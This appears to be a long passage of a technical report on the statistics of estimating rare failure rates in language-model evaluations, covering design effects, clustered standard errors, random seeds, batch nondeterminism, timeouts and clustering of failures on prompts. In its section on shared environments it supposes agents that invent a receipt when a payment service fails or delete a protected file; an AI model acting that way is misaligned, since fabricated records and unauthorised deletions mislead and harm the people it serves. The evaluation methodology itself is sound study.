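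*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, runs each model 30 times on each of 225 short scenarios at temperature zero, or 6,750 runs per model. The repeated runs were nearly identical. Counting them as separate observations would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The study therefore uses the scenario as its unit of analysis.

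Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance from sampling is 1/6. At temperature zero, the sampling variance disappears, but every probability is rounded to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4.

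The total variance is 1/4 in both cases, so an evaluator who asks each question once gains nothing from changing the temperature. An evaluator who asks each question several times is worse off, because repeated draws at temperature 1 would have averaged out the sampling variance, while only new questions can reduce the variance between questions. Changing the temperature can also change the expected score, which moves from 67% to 75% in Miller's second example.

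### One bad prompt in a thousand

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The failure rate over all prompts is 1 in 10,000, and ρ is almost exactly 0.1. An evaluator who runs 100,000 trials should expect ten failures.

If she draws 100 prompts and runs each 1,000 times, the result depends on whether any of the 100 is bad. The chance that none is bad is 0.999^100, or about 90%, and in that case she sees no failures. If exactly one is bad, she sees about 100 failures and estimates the rate at 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. Over many repetitions her estimates would average out to the true rate, but a single estimate is almost never close to it.

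If an evaluator draws 100,000 different prompts and runs each once, every trial has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%.

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100.8 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.9 | 9,200 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 52,700 | 0.15% |
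| 100,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 0.005% |

If an evaluator saw no failures on 100 prompts and applied the rule of three to all 100,000 trials, she would report an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, which is below the true rate of 10 in 100,000. This would happen in 90% of evaluations, although the method is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. The bound would be valid for the average failure rate over her 100 prompts, which is zero.

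Correcting for the design effect is hard after a clean run, because ρ can't be estimated from identical results. But μ can still be bounded without ρ. A prompt with failure rate p has a probability of at least p of failing at least once in m draws, so the share of prompts that would show a failure is at least μ. If none of K random prompts shows one, the rule of three puts that share, and therefore μ, below about 3/K. For 100 prompts the bound is about 3%, regardless of how many times each prompt ran.

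That bound is very weak for so much computing, but it can't be much tighter without an assumption about how risk varies between prompts. If 2% of all prompts failed every time, a random sample of 100 prompts would still include none of them 13% of the time.

### The beta-binomial model

A common assumption is that failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution. The number of failures in m draws on a random prompt then has a beta-binomial distribution. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, the average failure rate is a/(a + b) and the intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The beta-binomial has one more parameter than the binomial and approaches it as ρ approaches zero.

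Kaur prefers this model to the shortcut of putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula. The design effect describes the variance of the estimate, and two populations with the same variance can have very different chances of producing no failures. In the example above, with 100 prompts and 1,000 draws each, the shortcut puts that chance at just over 90%, which is almost exactly right. If the failure rates instead followed a beta distribution with the same average and the same ρ, the shortcut would still give just over 90%, but the actual chance would be 65% because more of the prompts would carry some risk.

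The beta-binomial is also an assumption, and an evaluator who used it for the population in the example would get 65% when the right answer is 90%. But it does allow for correlation. Zhang and Martinez compared it with the binomial on 52,500 ratings from seven openly available language models, estimating how often each language model accepted a wrong answer and using human labels as the truth. The binomial's 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 42 settings. The beta-binomial's intervals contained it in about 90% of the easier half of the settings and 57% of the harder half. Most of the misses in the harder half came from settings in which the language models were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

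Kaur also shows how a published result can leave the unit of analysis unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. As a share of prompts, four in 328 has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced at least one harmful response, the total could be anything from 4 to 20 out of 1,640.

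### Clustered standard errors

When an evaluation does record some failures, the evaluator can estimate the effect of correlation from the data without assuming a beta distribution. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method that social scientists use for data such as pupils grouped in schools. The ordinary variance formula squares each score's distance from the average score and adds up the squares. The clustered version also multiplies the distances for every pair of scores in the same group and adds the products:

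SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same group.

If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If the scores are identical, the standard error is the same as if each group were counted once.

Miller recomputed the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three public benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same maths problems in several languages. The last column is the design effect, which is the square of the ratio.

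| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |

On DROP, the ordinary formula overstated the amount of information about ninefold. On RACE-H, correcting for the groups made hardly any difference, so an evaluator can't assume that grouped questions need a large correction. These groups contain related questions rather than repeated draws, but the same formula applies to both. For repeated draws, Miller separately notes that pooling all the answers to all the questions into one standard error breaks the assumption of independence. He recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

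The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every output from any of them into one group. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Paraphrases written from the same original are not independent evidence about the population, and putting them in separate groups would treat them as if they were.

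Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues showed that clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. Part of the problem is that the variation between groups has to be estimated from those few groups. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% average accuracy on texts by different people, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time. A further correction for the small number of people raised coverage to 94.7%.

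Clustered standard errors are even less reliable when failures are rare. If only one prompt out of 100 produces any failures, the estimate of the variance between prompts depends entirely on that prompt. If no prompt produces a failure, every prompt's observed failure rate equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero.

Comparing two models on the same prompts gives a more precise result if both tend to fail on the same ones, because much of the error from the choice of prompts cancels. If the models' failure rates have the same variance across prompts and a correlation of 0.5, sharing prompts halves the variance that the choice of prompts adds to the estimated difference. *Who Gets Named* doesn't apply its design effect to comparisons between models because that would widen the error bars when they should be narrower.

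### The models a training recipe could produce

So far the weights have been fixed, which is right for an evaluator studying an existing model. But a developer might want to know whether a training method reliably produces safe models, or might hope that a clean result for this year's model is evidence about next year's.

The weights are then random, because another training run with a different seed would have produced different ones. Let μ(w) be the failure rate of a model with weights w, averaged over all prompts. If the evaluator tests one model on K random prompts with m draws each, the variance of the estimate, as an estimate of the average over possible models, has three parts:

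Var(μ(w)) + (average variance between prompts)/K + (average sampling variance)/(Km).

More draws reduce the third part of the variance, and more prompts reduce the second and third. Neither affects the first part, Var(μ(w)), because every trial uses the same weights. For this target quantity, one model is a sample of one, so Var(μ(w)) cannot be estimated from it.

Suppose each training run of a recipe has a 10% chance of producing a model with a 1% failure rate, and otherwise produces a model that never fails. The average failure rate over possible models is 1 in 1,000. A developer trains one model and tests it on a million different prompts without a failure. The bound of 3 per million is correct for that model, and the developer can release it with some confidence. But the next training run still has a 10% chance of producing a model that fails. As evidence about the recipe, the million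 trials count as only one observation without a failure, which rules out only average failure rates above 95%.

To bring that bound down to 1%, the developer would have to train about 300 models and find no failures in any of them. Nobody does this with large models, so a claim about the recipe has to rest on something else, such as experiments with smaller models or an understanding of why the training works. A new generation of models usually comes from a different recipe, and the old model is not a sample from that recipe.

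### How an unknown rate links future failures

The same reasoning applies to failures that haven't happened yet. Once a company releases a model, every copy has the same unknown failure rate. If the rate is higher than the company thought, it is higher for all of the model's users at once.

Suppose an evaluator begins with a uniform prior, treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees no failures in n trials. The probability of a clean run of n trials at rate p is (1 − p)^n, and its average over the prior is 1/(n + 1). The average probability of n + N clean trials is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next N trials are also clean:

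(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After a million clean trials, the chance that the next million are also clean is 50%, and the chance that the next nine million are clean is 10%. The average value of p is then about 1 per million. If the evaluator knew that p was exactly 1 per million, the chance of nine million clean trials would be about 0.01%. Long runs without a failure are much more likely when the rate is unknown, because the rate might be far below its average. Long runs with many failures are also more likely. If the next trial fails, the average value of p doubles to about 2 per million, whereas a failure would not change a known rate.

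These numbers depend heavily on the uniform prior. An evaluator might instead start with a 50% probability that the model can never fail, and use the uniform prior otherwise. After a million clean trials, she would be almost certain that it can never fail, and would put the chance of another million clean trials at more than 99.9999%. In theory, a model sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded can't have a failure rate of exactly zero, since every possible output has some probability. But the rate could be so small that nobody would ever see a failure, so the choice of prior remains a matter of judgement.

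The formula also assumes that past and future trials share the same failure rate and are independent given that rate. If future users will write new prompts, n should be the number of different prompts in the test, provided those prompts were a random sample of what users write. An evaluator with a million clean trials on 100 prompts could then safely count only 100 trials, and the chance of no failures on the next 100 new prompts would be about 50%.

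## Tests of seeds, temperature zero and batching in parallel sampling

The proof that repeated runs of one model on one prompt are independent relies on each run having its own random numbers. But a program may give the same random numbers to many workers. All runs on a server at a given moment may also share the same serving conditions, which the proof includes in each run's randomness.

### Giving each worker its own random stream

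A conventional pseudorandom generator keeps an internal state and updates it to produce each number. An evaluator can share one generator among workers by cutting its sequence into long blocks, one for each worker. *Parallel Random Number Generation*, from the documentation of the Python library NumPy, describes a function that jumps a generator ahead as if it had produced at least 2^64 numbers. Each worker starts one jump after the previous worker, and no worker could reach the end of its block.

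Another method hashes the seed together with the worker's number, so that even neighbouring inputs give unrelated starting states. The chance that any two of a million such streams coincide is about 2^−88, or less than one in 10^26, according to NumPy's documentation.

A counter-based generator computes its Nth random number by scrambling N itself. It has no state to update, so a program can compute that number without first computing the N − 1 numbers before it, according to the website of Random123, the software that accompanies *Parallel Random Numbers*. In that 2011 paper, Salmon, Moraes and colleagues introduced several of these generators and found no discernible correlation in their output. A key selects the stream of numbers. If the evaluator uses the trial's number as the key, trial 48,213 gets the same random numbers whichever worker runs it, and she can rerun that trial alone later.

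### Copied seeds

Programs often create workers by copying a main process, and the copy can include the state of its random number generator. According to a bug report for inference-perf, a tool that tests language-model servers under load, the tool copied its text generator to every worker without giving it a new seed, so all the workers produced the same "random" text. If an evaluation generated its prompts this way, 100 workers would all test the same prompts.

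PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, has a similar problem. It gives each data-loading worker a different seed, but workers may share seeds for other libraries such as NumPy, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*. Workers that share a NumPy seed return identical random numbers. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) provides a short function that sets new seeds in each worker.

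Sometimes a shared seed is deliberate. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can split one model across several processors, which may all have to choose the same token. WoosukKwon (2025) therefore changed the default seed from none to 0, noting that the first few outputs could now be the same in every run. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, 0 is still the default and applies even above temperature zero. An evaluator who starts 100 separate copies of vLLM without setting seeds and sends each the same prompts in the same order may therefore get many repeated outputs.

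Adding the worker's number to the seed gives each worker a different stream within one run, but streams can still repeat between runs. With a seed of 5000, a hundred workers use seeds 5000 to 5099. If the evaluator repeats the run with a seed of 5001, the workers use 5001 to 5100, and 99 of the 100 streams are repeats. NumPy's documentation calls this method unsafe because people often change the seed by only one or two when they repeat a run. The training library verl uses the same method to make copies of a model produce different outputs, according to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*.

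Copied streams leave the estimated failure rate correct on average but make it much noisier. Suppose the true rate is 3 per million and 100 workers all run the same 10,000 trials. With 97% probability, those trials contain no failure and the evaluator reports a million clean trials. Otherwise, every failure appears 100 times, so she reports a rate of at least 100 per million.

### A thousand answers at temperature zero

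At temperature zero the random stream should not matter, since the model always takes the most probable token. In September 2025 Thinking Machines tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The remaining differences arose at later tokens. When the team switched to software whose calculations did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

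The variation begins with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order of addition depends on the batch size because of how a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among its cores. A large batch has enough work for each core to compute whole sums. In a small batch some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This is faster, but it groups the numbers differently.

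The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but the batch size varies with the server's load, so a user sees random variation. Running one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive.

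Batch-invariant software uses the same order of addition for every batch size, which makes it slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 outputs with it, compared with 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another program for running language models. Two separate training runs using that mode produced identical curves.

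### Why rounding noise is not a sample from the model

The split of 992 to eight shows how often conditions on the server led to each token, not that the model gave "New York City" a probability of 0.8%. Rounding can change a greedy choice only if the top two tokens are close to a tie, and sampling at temperature 1 would choose each of two tied tokens about equally often. If "New York City" counted as a failure, the measured failure rate of 0.8% would depend on the server's workload and might be quite different an hour later.

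Requests on the same server at the same time can also share their rounding errors. Thinking Machines notes that in most software, a request's position in the batch does not affect its result, so a hundred copies of a prompt in one batch at temperature zero will probably all get the same answer. Suppose a prompt fails only when the batch is small, and the batch is small 1% of the time. An evaluator who sends 1,000 copies at once may see 1,000 failures or none, while one who spreads them over several weeks would see about ten.

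The covariance between two trials that share server conditions is the variance of the failure rate across those conditions, just as with a shared prompt. At temperature zero, that variance can be large for a prompt where the top tokens are nearly tied. At temperature 1 it is usually small, because each request has its own random stream and a slight change in the token probabilities rarely changes the outcome. Rounding noise does not make greedy runs more informative about new prompts, since their effective sample size is still roughly the number of prompts.

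### How much numerical precision matters

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects benchmark scores. They ran four small models on five benchmarks under 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They compared three number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two to three significant digits, FP16 keeps about three, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

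With greedy decoding in BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, which is fewer than three of the 30 problems. In FP32 the accuracy did not vary. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points, although the text of over 90% of the answers differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the differences in the text therefore did not change the score.

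This model writes out a long chain of reasoning, so small errors have many chances to change a token. The two models that answer directly varied less on AIME, by 1.7 and 1.9 points. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, while in another "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding had moved each probability by about three percentage points.

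The same study reports that rounding also affects sampled outputs. The DeepSeek model's AIME score, averaged over 16 sampled runs in BF16, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. Ordinary sampling could explain this, because 16 runs of 30 problems give 480 answers, and a score based on 480 independent answers can have a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 runs, scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which the researchers attribute to the small number of problems. The evidence that rounding adds much noise to sampled runs is therefore weak, although rounding does prevent anyone from repeating them exactly.

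FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

### Can rounding change the rate of a rare failure?

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four types of GPU, at batch sizes from 2 to 16. In each setting they ran test questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the outputs diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as five percentage points. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9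 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

Fu and colleagues measured absolute changes in probability, but relative changes are more important for rare failures, which often depend on improbable tokens. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, p = e^z/Σe^z. If one logit changes by a small amount δ, its token's probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. Dividing by p gives a relative change of about (1 − p)δ, which is largest for the rarest tokens.

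Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the logits was about the same at every probability. Noise of 0.1 could raise a token's probability from 50% to about 52.5%, a relative change of 5%. The same noise could raise a probability of one in a million to about 1.1 in a million, a relative change of 10%. The second change is far too small to see in their measurements, but it has twice the relative effect on the rate of a failure that depends on that token.

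Even so, 10% is small compared with the sampling error in most estimates of rare failures, which falls to 10% only with about a hundred expected failures. Rounding noise also mostly averages out as server conditions change. If it raises the logit by 0.1 half the time and lowers it by 0.1 the other half, the token's average probability rises by only 0.5%. The noise can accumulate if a failure requires many unlikely tokens. With ten such tokens and independent noise of 0.1 in each logit, the probability of the whole output typically changes by about a third, but the average probability rises by only about 5%.

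Rounding could have a larger effect where the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used top-p sampling to keep only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Rounding can include a token near the cut-off in one run and exclude it in the next. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because when a refusal and a harmful reply are nearly tied, rounding can change a prompt from never failing to always failing.

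Fu and colleagues tested only BF16 on single GPUs, with multiple-choice questions as prompts, and did not measure failures. They found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, so an evaluator can't yet assume that a particular batch size will reduce variation.

### Trials that run out of time

Evaluators often set a time limit for each trial and drop trials that exceed it. Let a be the share of failing trials that finish in time and b the share of harmless trials that do. For rare failures, the measured rate is about a/b times the true rate. If half of the failing trials and 99% of the harmless ones finish in time, a true rate of 10 per million gives a measured rate of about 5 per million, and running more trials does not correct the error.

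Retrying slow trials with new random numbers doesn't help, because each retry has the same chances of failing and of running out of time as the original. The trials that eventually finish therefore have the same failure rate as if the evaluator had dropped the slow ones. She should let the original trial finish, or rerun it with the same random stream and a longer time limit. If that is impossible, counting every unfinished trial as a failure gives a safe upper limit, though often a very high one.

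A deadline for the whole evaluation has a similar effect. Researchers who simulate queues and machine breakdowns have studied this problem for decades. Glynn and Heidelberger (1990) showed in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations* that on one processor the bias shrinks faster than 1/t as the available time t grows. In *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (1991), they showed that if processors are added without extending the deadline, the bias remains and the average of the finished runs converges to the wrong value.

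They also proved that no formula using only what happened before the deadline can correct this in every case. Suppose harmless trials take 5 seconds, failing trials take 20, and every worker stops after 12 seconds. No failing trial finishes, so the failure count is zero whatever the true rate is.

Zhang and Chen (2017), in *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing*, calculated the bias for a quantity that is proportional to running time. By their formula, one processor with time for only one run of average length gives an estimate that is 58% too low. With time for five such runs, the estimate is 3% too low. For a given deadline, adding processors makes the bias worse. The bias for failure rates would be different, since it depends on how much longer failing trials take.

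Glynn and Heidelberger solve this problem by letting a worker continue past the deadline only if it hasn't finished any trials. Each worker then reports its own average, and the average of those is unbiased. This is an exception to the rule that workers should pool their counts, because the number of trials each worker completes here depends on the trials' results. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance and waiting for all of them to finish, but then she can't predict how long the evaluation will take.

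### Agents that share files and services

AI agents add further connections between trials because they can use tools and change things outside the model. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) distinguish the randomness of token sampling from variation in the databases, web pages and files that an agent uses. A fixed seed can't stop a web page from changing or an external service from timing out. According to verl's documentation, one reason training runs with tool-using agents can't be repeated exactly is that the tools take varying amounts of time.

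Separate seeds also don't make agents independent if they share an environment. Suppose 1,000 agents work on the same folder and a failure means deleting a particular file. Once one agent has deleted it, the others can't, so the evaluator counts at most one failure. Shared conditions can also make agents fail together. If a payment service goes down for ten minutes and agents respond by inventing a receipt, every agent that calls the service during the outage may fail. A fault that routes some requests to misconfigured servers can also cause failures together.

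If a service stores an answer and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, a thousand requests produce only one draw from the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran openly available models mostly on their own hardware, partly because commercial services may have undisclosed caches that would interfere with tests of repeated questions.

Evaluators can remove most of these connections by giving each agent a fresh copy of the files and databases. For external services, Hydari and Iqbal suggest replaying recorded responses. Trials that use the same recording are independent only given that recording. To estimate the failure rate over the varied conditions that real users will meet, evaluators need many different recordings, just as they need many different prompts.

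### Checking for duplicates and uneven counts

An evaluator can look for copied streams by counting duplicate outputs. Two independent runs of a prompt give the same output with a probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible outputs. For a yes-or-no answer this is at least a half, so duplicates are normal. For a page of text at temperature 1 it is usually close to zero, so even a few exact duplicates are suspicious. If two workers produce the same outputs in the same order, they probably started from the same seed.

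Comparing the openings of outputs is also useful, because rounding can make copies diverge partway through. The Feynman experiment produced 80 distinct outputs, but all of them had the same first 100 tokens.

The spread of failure counts between workers provides another check. Suppose ten workers each run 1,000 trials on the same prompts and there are 50 failures in total. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, and the binomial formula predicts that the variance between the workers' counts will be 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 5. The table gives three possible results.

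| Failures on each of the ten workers | Observed variance | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 5, 2, 7, 6, 4 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 0, 1, 14, 2, 0, 12, 3, 1, 15, 2 | 37.1 | 7.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the trials are independent and all workers have the same failure rate, the ratio for ten workers will be between 0.3 and 2.1 about 95% of the time. The counts in the top row are therefore unremarkable. In the middle row, three workers have 41 of the 50 failures, perhaps because they ran a different version of the model or were active during an outage. If the evaluator can't find the cause, she can treat the ratio as a rough design effect, which makes the 10,000 trials equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones. Independent workers would split 50 failures as evenly as in the bottom row only about once in two million evaluations, so copied seeds are a much more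 likely explanation.

Such a check needs a reasonable number of failures, because with three failures among 100 workers, almost any pattern is compatible with independence. In that case, the evaluator can apply the same test to something more common, such as refusals or answers above a certain length, since copied streams and server faults would usually affect those too. She can also group the trials by hour instead of by worker, which detects changes in server load better.

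Neither check can detect a dependence that affects all the workers equally. If they all run the same 100 prompts, differences in risk between those prompts don't increase the spread between the workers' counts, and may reduce it. So the counts can match the binomial prediction and still be poor evidence about other prompts.

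## Measurements of how failures cluster on particular prompts

An evaluator has to compare results between prompts to find a risky prompt that every worker runs. Researchers have done this mostly for wrong answers to maths questions, mistakes in grading and failed software tasks, which are common and easy to score. Severe failures, such as giving someone real help with a weapon, are rare and hard to score, so most of these measurements are only indirect evidence about them.

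### Arithmetic errors that depend on one number

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied models that almost always succeed. "Five nines" means a 99.999% success rate. The team turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, filled in each template in about 100,000 ways, and ran three fairly small models on all the variants. A model failed a variant if the majority vote among several of its answers was wrong or tied.

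In the three leading cases, a single value of a number in the problem accounted for more than 80% of the failures. If the numbers made no difference, the failures would be spread equally across all possible values.

| Model | Template | Value with the most failures | Share of failures | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water mixed in a ratio | 1 part water | 86% | 7% |
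| gpt-oss-20b | Coloured juggling balls | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 35 units of land | 81% | 11% |

When the sugar problem had one part water, Qwen tended to convert a cup of water into 16 teaspoons, although the problem needs no conversion. In one example, gpt-oss calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Changing the names, drinks or places in a problem made little difference.

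An evaluator who wrote her own sugar problems and happened not to use one part water in any of them would miss 86% of Qwen's failures. Her estimate would be about 15% of the true failure rate over the template, however many variants she ran.

Failures clustered less in other cases. Gemini failed on 2.6% of the variants of a problem about popcorn, for example, and those failures were spread much more evenly. In general, the rarer the failures were, the more they clustered. This pattern would matter a great deal if it also held for severe failures, but the evidence comes from small models doing arithmetic. The study also could not measure clustering where failures were rarest, because in 100,000 variants gpt-oss had no failures on four of the nine templates and Gemini had none on five.

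The team used the clustering to reduce the number of runs. They found which values produced failures, sampled those values more often and corrected the estimate for the oversampling, as a later section explains. For Gemini on the fruit template, this needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. No other combination of model and template reduced the runs by more than a factor of about 17. Favouring some values gains nothing if failures are spread evenly, and on the popcorn template the saving was close to zero. The 156-fold saving was for votes among 16 answers, and the saving for the same model and template was almost nothing with votes among four.

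### Why majority voting leaves the systematic errors

The size of the vote matters because voting removes scattered errors and keeps repeated ones. If a model answers a prompt wrongly 10% of the time and votes over 16 answers, at least half of them will be wrong in only about one vote in 16,000. On a prompt it answers wrongly 70% of the time, at least half will be wrong in 97% of votes.

Suppose a test has 99 prompts of the first kind and one of the second. With single answers, the bad prompt produces about 7% of the errors. Voting among 16 answers makes the model much more accurate, but the bad prompt then produces more than 99% of the remaining errors, nearly all of them the same mistake.

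Kim and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Gemini's failure rate on the fruit template fell from 0.87% with votes among four answers to 0.13% with eight and 0.095% with 16. In the largest votes, almost every remaining failure involved the same two numbers. Qwen's rate on the same template fell only from 0.44% to 0.31% between votes of four and 16, so most of its errors there must have been repeated. The team drew the votes from stored answers, with only 16 per variant for Qwen, so a variant with an unlucky set would look like a systematic failure.

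Zhang and Martinez simulated how correlation between ratings affects majority voting. Their simulated judge wrongly accepted 15% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones. A single rating was right about 86% of the time. A majority vote among ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time when the ratings were independent, but only 88.5% of the time when they had a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the vote was no more accurate than a single rating.

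Voting also changes which failure rate is being estimated. The failure rate for votes among 16 answers can differ several-fold from the rate for a product that gives each user one answer, so it is a poor guide to that product's reliability.

### What the measured correlations refer to

Several studies have measured the intraclass correlation ρ, but they group trials in different ways, so their values are not estimates of one quantity.

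Zhang and Martinez repeatedly ran identical prompts on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The models judged whether each of 150 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, at temperature 0.7 and under three versions of the instructions. The correlation between ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A higher temperature would probably have made the ratings more varied and less correlated.

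Larger models did not have lower correlations. With the standard instructions, the model with 1 billion weights had the highest correlation and one with 26 billion had the second highest. The models were also poor at predicting which items would cause trouble. When Zhang and Martinez asked them to rate each item's difficulty, the ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variance for four of the six models they could compare.

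De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, studied questions that are related but not identical. They generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions about which repair fits a given fault, roughly 44 from each of 118 rules that engineers had written for air handlers, boilers and other equipment. They report an average ρ of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and makes the set equivalent to about 130 independent questions.

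Their other results suggest a smaller effect. If ρ were 0.896, a model with 75% accuracy would get nearly everything right on some rules and nearly everything wrong on others, with a standard deviation in accuracy of about 41 percentage points between rules. The measured standard deviation averaged 22 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24 and a design effect of about 11. The team also calculated error bars with the rule as the unit. These were 3.2 times wider than the ordinary ones, which implies a similar design effect of about 10. The 5,180 questions are therefore probably equivalent to closer to 500 independent questions than to 130, which is still too few to separate the top models on the benchmark.

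Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how such clustering affects error bars. A maths model with 1.5 billion weights took tests of 100 problems, all variants of school problems, and Qiu varied the number of templates they came from. The standard deviation of the score between tests was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, because its formula does not account for templates. It contained the true score in 99% of the tests with 100 templates and 54% of those with ten.

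Software tasks clustered much less. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu used the public results of 129 systems on it. The typical correlation between tasks from the same repository was 0.037. Coverage fell from 95% for 40 tasks chosen at random to 83% for 40 tasks from a single repository. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Much of this clustering arose because some repositories have harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty reduced the correlation to 0.012.

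The result can also depend on the scoring rule. For Qiu's maths model, the correlation between variants of a template was 0.74 when each attempt counted separately, but 0.28 on the same templates when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Study | What trials in a group share | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | The same prompt, with the same answer to rate | 0.50 to 0.93 |
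| De Silva and colleagues | The same maintenance rule | 0.896 as reported, about 0.24 from the spread between rules |
| Qiu | The same maths template | 0.74 |
| Qiu | The same code repository | 0.037 |

A high correlation doesn't prove that the shared source is the cause. Qiu also grouped the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, and the correlation was 0.40 even though the problems in a group had no common source. Drawing whole groups at random changed the mix of easy and hard problems from test to test, and ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, coverage rose to 99%.

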